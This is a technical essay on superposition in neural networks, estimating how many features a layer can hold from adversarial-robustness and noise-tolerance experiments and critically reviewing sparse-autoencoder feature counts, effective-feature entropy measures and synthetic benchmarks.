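Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change chosen to cause as much error as possible. Such a change causes far more error than random noise of the same length. A vector of length r can shift one chosen reading by r, while a random vector of the same length in 3,072 dimensions typically shifts it by r/55.

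Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks, each on features of a different sparsity. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the differences in sparsity could affect vulnerability in other ways. They also found that adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition.

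*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studied this question in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. In the clearest experiment, 30 features had values of up to 6, and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. Half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, and each attack was a tenth as long as the average input. With this adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, leaving 1.5 features per dimension. With ordinary training, they kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

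This trade-off is real, but the experiment makes it extreme. By a rough calculation, the attacks had a length of about 1, five times the largest possible value of a weak feature, so an attack could easily create or erase one. Dropping a weak feature also adds little error, because its squared values are 900 times smaller than those of a strong one. So we can't tell from this experiment how much noise a network would tolerate to represent one more feature of ordinary size.

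Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept features did, and suggests this as a second reason the network dropped them. But he rescaled all directions to length one before measuring interference, and the dropped features' directions had been shorter than 0.01. These directions may be little more than leftovers from training, so their overlaps are weak evidence about why the network dropped the features.

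Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard relative to the network's capacity, but could have the opposite effect, leading to more features, when the task was easy. A network with unused capacity may use some of it for additional features that make it more robust.

### Why tolerated noise doesn't cap interference

Experiments that disturb a layer's activations measure only how much additional noise it can tolerate, so their results don't establish a limit on its number of features. If the layer can tolerate a total noise variance of T and interference already contributes I, the experiments measure T − I, which can be larger or smaller than I. A low tolerance for added noise could therefore mean that the layer has very many features rather than few.

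Unlike added random noise, interference is the same every time the same combination of features is active, so later layers can learn to subtract it or even use it. A model may therefore tolerate much more interference than random noise.

When a model is trained with rounding, its weights can adapt to large rounding errors. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression Scaling Laws* that training remained surprisingly stable even when they rounded both weights and activations to very few bits. Chen and colleagues note in their study of 4-bit training that switching the rounding off afterwards doesn't restore the performance of an unrounded model and may even make the model worse. A language model's weights have presumably adapted to interference in the same way, since it was there throughout training.

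Averaging the damage over tokens can also make a model look more tolerant than it is. Suppose a disturbance destroys 10,000 features, each active once in a million tokens. About 1% of tokens then contain one of them. If losing a feature adds 1 to the KL divergence on those tokens, the average rises by only 0.01. Heimersheim and Mendel used a divergence of 0.5 to mark the end of a plateau, so this loss could easily go unnoticed within a plateau. Lee and Heimersheim warn that relying on the mean alone may oversimplify how a model responds.

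### From 40 degrees to a number of features

Suppose we ignore these objections and require interference to be no larger than the noise at the end of the GPT-2 plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel's rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000 give p = 0.005. With η = 0.70, the tolerated variance is

s² = 0.70 × 100/768 = 0.092,

and the limit is 768 × (1 + 0.092/0.005), or about 15,000 features.

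This number depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If we assume 200,000 features instead of 20,000, with 100 still active, p falls to 0.0005 and the limit rises to about 142,000. The formula always returns 768 plus 70% of the number of features we assume, because we measured the noise relative to activations that the features produce.

To avoid this circularity, we can require the number we put in to be within the limit that comes out. This gives

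m ≤ n/(1 − η),

which no longer depends on k or p. For GPT-2 small's stream, the limit is then about 2,600 features, but it changes drastically with the angle:

| Angle at which the plateau ends | η | Largest consistent number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.33 | 1,150 |
| 40° | 0.70 | 2,600 |
| 44° | 0.93 | 11,400 |
| 45° or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The angle is not precise enough for this calculation. Heimersheim and Mendel read it from a curve that rises gradually, and a different criterion for the end of the plateau could easily shift it by five degrees. Activations also have a component that is the same for every input, which adds to their length without representing any of the sparse features. If this component accounted for 30% of the squared length, the noise at 40 degrees would be at least as large as the interference from any number of features, and the calculation would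 give no limit on how many the layer can hold.

The same calculation for 4-bit rounding gives 3,099 features in 3,072 neurons, or almost no superposition. Depending on the experiment, the result therefore ranges from barely more features than neurons to no limit. This range also assumes that interference is smaller than the spare margin, which none of the experiments establishes. A better estimate would have to measure noise relative to the size of individual features, which requires finding those features first.

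## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually look for a layer's features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions. The number of directions in the dictionary is not a reliable count of virtual neurons, because some of them may not be features of the layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to an MLP layer in four steps.

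1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the vector a of all n neuron values at each token.
2. For each of the D dictionary entries, calculate an activation fᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·(a − b) + cᵢ), where vᵢ is a reading direction and b and cᵢ are constants.
3. Rebuild the neuron values as â = b + Σ fᵢwᵢ, where every dictionary direction wᵢ has length one.
4. Adjust all directions and constants to minimize the average of |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

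The first term of this loss makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second, the sparsity penalty, keeps most entries inactive. Without the penalty, we could learn nothing about features from the dictionary, because entries pointing in the positive and negative directions of each neuron axis could reconstruct any activation exactly.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size D before training, so D does not measure m. Some entries never become active, and the number that do is a lower limit on m only if no two of them belong to the same feature. The average number of active entries per token estimates k, but it depends on the penalty λ. Some of Bricken and colleagues' runs had hundreds of entries active at once, and others had fewer.

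Interference is an error in reading one feature from the activations. The activations are the sum of all active features, however much their directions overlap, so overlap alone doesn't cause reconstruction error. That error arises when the dictionary lacks some features, when some features aren't single directions, or when the encoder misreads the activations. Only the misreadings can come from interference, so if we trust the dictionary's k, k/n is a better estimate of the interference variance than the reconstruction error is.

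Step 2 is a projection followed by a threshold, so it has the same limits as that readout. Li and colleagues' formula for the best threshold implies that, with 131,072 features in random directions across 512 neurons, readings are nearly error-free only when no more than about ten features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose such a weak readout because a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access.

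### The first count on an MLP layer

Bricken et al. (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a model with a single transformer block, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied the dictionary with 4,096 entries most closely. Of these entries, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active less than once in a million tokens and looked like artifacts of training. That leaves 3,636 features, or about 7 per neuron.

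One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale up to 14, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. So the dictionary contained far more interpretable directions than the layer has neurons.

Bricken and colleagues think the layer has more than 3,636 features, because larger dictionaries kept turning up new and rarer ones. They also replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions survived. The share was 79% with a dictionary of 4,096 entries and 94.5% with one of 131,072. They think such percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is, since a model trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar ones.

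Many entries in the largest dictionary are probably variants of one another or follow some regular pattern, rather than being separately computed features. This MLP layer has 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 weights, exactly as many as the dictionary has entries. If every entry were live and the layer computed an arbitrary feature for each, the bit-counting estimate would require every weight to hold about 17 useful bits, which is implausible.

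### Measured values of p and k

Bricken and colleagues report that their features are typically active on one in a thousand to one in a million tokens. One feature, which responds to abbreviated names of PLOS journals in citations, is active on 0.02% of tokens.

With 512 neurons and a tolerance of s² = 0.05, the average-noise formula allows 26,000 features at p = 0.001 and 2.6 million at p = 0.00001. In both cases, about 26 features are active at a time.

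The 3,636 features take up little of that allowance. Even if each were active on one token in a thousand, they would contribute only 3.6 active features per token on average. If their frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the typical range, they would contribute about 0.5. So in a dictionary with ten or more active entries per token, most of those entries must be features with frequencies above this range.

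We can't determine k from these frequencies, because their sum depends on the most common features and on λ. Heimersheim and Mendel's figure of 100 active features for GPT-2 small was also an assumption.

### Larger dictionaries

Researchers have since trained much larger dictionaries. Bereska and colleagues mention millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and similar results for OpenAI's GPT-4. The method still produces interpretable entries at that scale, but the totals also depend on how large a dictionary the researchers were able to train. An autoencoder with 157,000 entries for one MLP layer of GPT-2 small would need nearly a billion parameters, about eight times as many as the model has. Shi and colleagues note that one public collection of dictionaries took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

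### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues try to get a count that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They weight each entry by its share of all activation. If qᵢ is the total activation of entry i over many inputs, divided by the total for all entries, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, with H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and F is the number of equally used entries that would have the same entropy. The measure weights entries by activation because the sparsity penalty limits total activation, so an entry should be strongly active only if it improves the reconstruction.

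| Dictionary | Entries | F |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 |
| Shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ | 4 | 3.4 |
| The same four, plus 1,000 rare entries with 1% of all activation between them | 1,004 | 3.8 |
| The four unequal entries, with the largest split into ten equal parts | 13 | 10.6 |

They argue that F is the smallest number of neurons that could carry these features without interference, so a layer with fewer than F neurons must be simulating a larger one. They therefore call F the number of virtual neurons and measure superposition as F/n, the number of virtual neurons per real neuron.

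The step from entropy to neurons is doubtful. The entropy gives the number of equally likely symbols we would need if each message named a single feature. But a layer has several features active at once, and without interference every independent feature needs its own dimension, however rarely it is active. Bereska and colleagues give the example of 1,000 features that need only 50 neurons because most are rarely active. Fifty neurons could represent them with little average error, but only through superposition. F therefore mainly leaves out the rare features, which should make up most of the virtual neurons if the superposition hypothesis is right. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks, not as a literal count.

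### What the entropy count shows

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 of the compressing toy networks, each with 20 features in 5 dimensions. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, then estimated the same values from an autoencoder's activations alone. The correlation between the two was 0.94. It supports using F to rank networks by superposition, but it doesn't show that the absolute numbers are right.

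They then applied it to several kinds of network:

- **Algorithmic tasks.** In transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the networks below that width, F fell along with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. F never rose clearly above n. They suggest that the features of these tasks are active too often to share dimensions.
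- **Dropout.** Switching off random neurons during training reduced F by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. A likely reason is that each feature then needs backup copies on several neurons, which leaves less room for others.
- **Adversarial training.** The opposite effects on easy and hard tasks were large. In image classifiers with only two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features and those with 512 gained them. The formula that subtracts outside noise from the tolerance predicts only losses, so it seems to apply when a network is short of capacity.

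The only language model measured was Pythia-70M, using existing dictionaries of 32,768 entries. In the second of its six MLP layers, which had the highest count, about 21,000 entries were active at least once. The text gives F as 5,600, but a figure caption gives it as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio treats the 512 dimensions of the layer's output as its neurons. The layer actually has 2,048 neurons, so the two values of F correspond to 2.7 and 4.9 virtual neurons per real neuron.

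### Features that split

The table of small examples shows that F grows when an entry splits. Entries split as dictionaries get larger. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to learn single entries for combinations of features. Suppose the layer represents "the" and "physics text" by two perpendicular directions of length one. With a separate entry for each, the total activation is 2 when both are present. A single entry for "the in physics text" can point halfway between them and rebuild the same sum with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. For 100 words and 50 contexts, there are 150 separate entries or 5,000 combined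 ones.

The combined features may also be real. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model can predict the next word better if it treats "the" in physics text as its own case, instead of adding a general prediction for "the" to one for physics. This feature is an AND of a word and a context, which an MLP layer is well suited to compute. One of the three base64 features also responds to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected. So the 5,000 entries could stand for 5,000 virtual neurons or for 150 features and many of their combinations, and we can't tell which from the dictionary alone.

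Bereska and colleagues tested whether F levels off in a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. With a penalty of at least 0.1, F stopped growing as they enlarged the dictionary. At 0.01 it kept growing at every size they tried, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They attribute the growth at 0.01 to splitting. They could make that judgment because they knew roughly how many features to expect, but nobody knows this for a language model.

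### Features that are not single directions

Some features may need more than one dimension. Bereska and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange certain concepts about time in a circle. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such "feature manifolds", continuous families of related directions, could explain why features keep splitting.

A circle in a plane shows how this affects a count. If only one entry may be active at a time, eight evenly spaced entries leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, and eighty leave 0.05%. Adding entries always reduces the error, so there is no natural number to stop at. Four entries at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active, but their total activation averages 27% more than that of one well-placed entry. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a large number of entries, even though the circle occupies only two dimensions.

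### Trained, random and repeated dictionaries

A dictionary can score well on evaluations without having learned much about the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, but they were worse for controlling a model's behavior on a specific task by changing a few dictionary entries.

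Dictionary entries can also be interpretable because of the text itself. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the dictionary's entries responded to a single token. Such entries are easy to describe, so when a language model predicted each entry's activations from a short description, the median score was higher for the shuffled model's entries than for the trained model's. But the effects of the shuffled model's entries on the output could be predicted no better than chance.

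Training a sparse autoencoder twice gives different dictionaries, an instability that Shi and colleagues list among the method's known failures. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two copies of their model, trained from different starting points. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are more reproducible than the neurons, but the remaining differences could come from either the models or the autoencoders.

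### When the true features are known

Synthetic data can help distinguish the limits of the layer from those of the sparse autoencoder. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. On average, 34 features are active at once, so k/n is 0.044, close to the tolerance of 0.05 in the running example. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

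They trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries and tested how well each entry detected its closest true feature. The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Linear probes, trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974. Their average accuracy was 99.98%, or roughly one wrong reading per input across the 4,096 features. A linear readout can therefore tolerate interference of about this size fairly well if it has the right directions. The autoencoders' shortfall came mostly from not finding those directions.

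A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with the wrong features. One design finds features in the activations by repeated subtraction, the simple form of nonlinear recovery. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this design explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because it used the overlaps between features to fit the activations with the wrong ones.

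This benchmark's dictionaries are deliberately too small, so it doesn't test whether an autoencoder can discover the number of features. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of the right size, with 3,200 entries for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally frequent, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Another design recovered 99.9% of them. When a few features were much more frequent than the rest, recovery ranged from 7% to 43%, and the features that the two popular designs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. The number of correctly recovered features can differ a thousandfold between designs, even when the activations come from the same known features.

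Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compare the crowding in their benchmark to that of a billion features in a model with about 2,000 dimensions, using each feature's largest overlap with any other, which is about 0.15 in the benchmark. But the benchmark has 21 features per dimension and the larger model would have 500,000, so this overlap is a poor guide to how many features a layer holds.

### Replies from defenders of the method

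Bricken and colleagues think a sparse autoencoder's results are still useful, though less detailed, if its dictionary size doesn't match the correct number of features, because a small dictionary summarizes the features and a larger one shows finer distinctions. They also think there may be no correct number.

Their best evidence that the features belong to the model is that switching on the feature for Arabic script makes the model more likely to output Arabic characters, even though the autoencoder gets no information about what later parts of the model do with the activations. Karvonen and colleagues used dictionary features from a chess model to reconstruct much of the board, with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for the same method on a model with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained model. These results support the claim that dictionaries contain real information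 about a network, but not the claim that they contain each feature exactly once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark so that every feature is a direction. They conclude that the failures on it must come from the autoencoders' design and training, which researchers can improve. Bereska and colleagues defend comparisons between networks measured with identical settings, and suggest counting only features that separate from each other consistently across dictionary sizes.

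Decomposing weights instead of activations has produced a count that stops growing as more components are made available. Shi and colleagues report that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple components, each with one input and one output direction. They varied the number of available components from half to four times the 38,912 of their main run, and about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use every time. In the sparse dictionaries they trained for comparison, the number in use grew with dictionary size. The figure isn't a count of virtual neurons, because it covers the attention layers as well as the MLP layers and a single component may serve several features. It may also be too low, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically.
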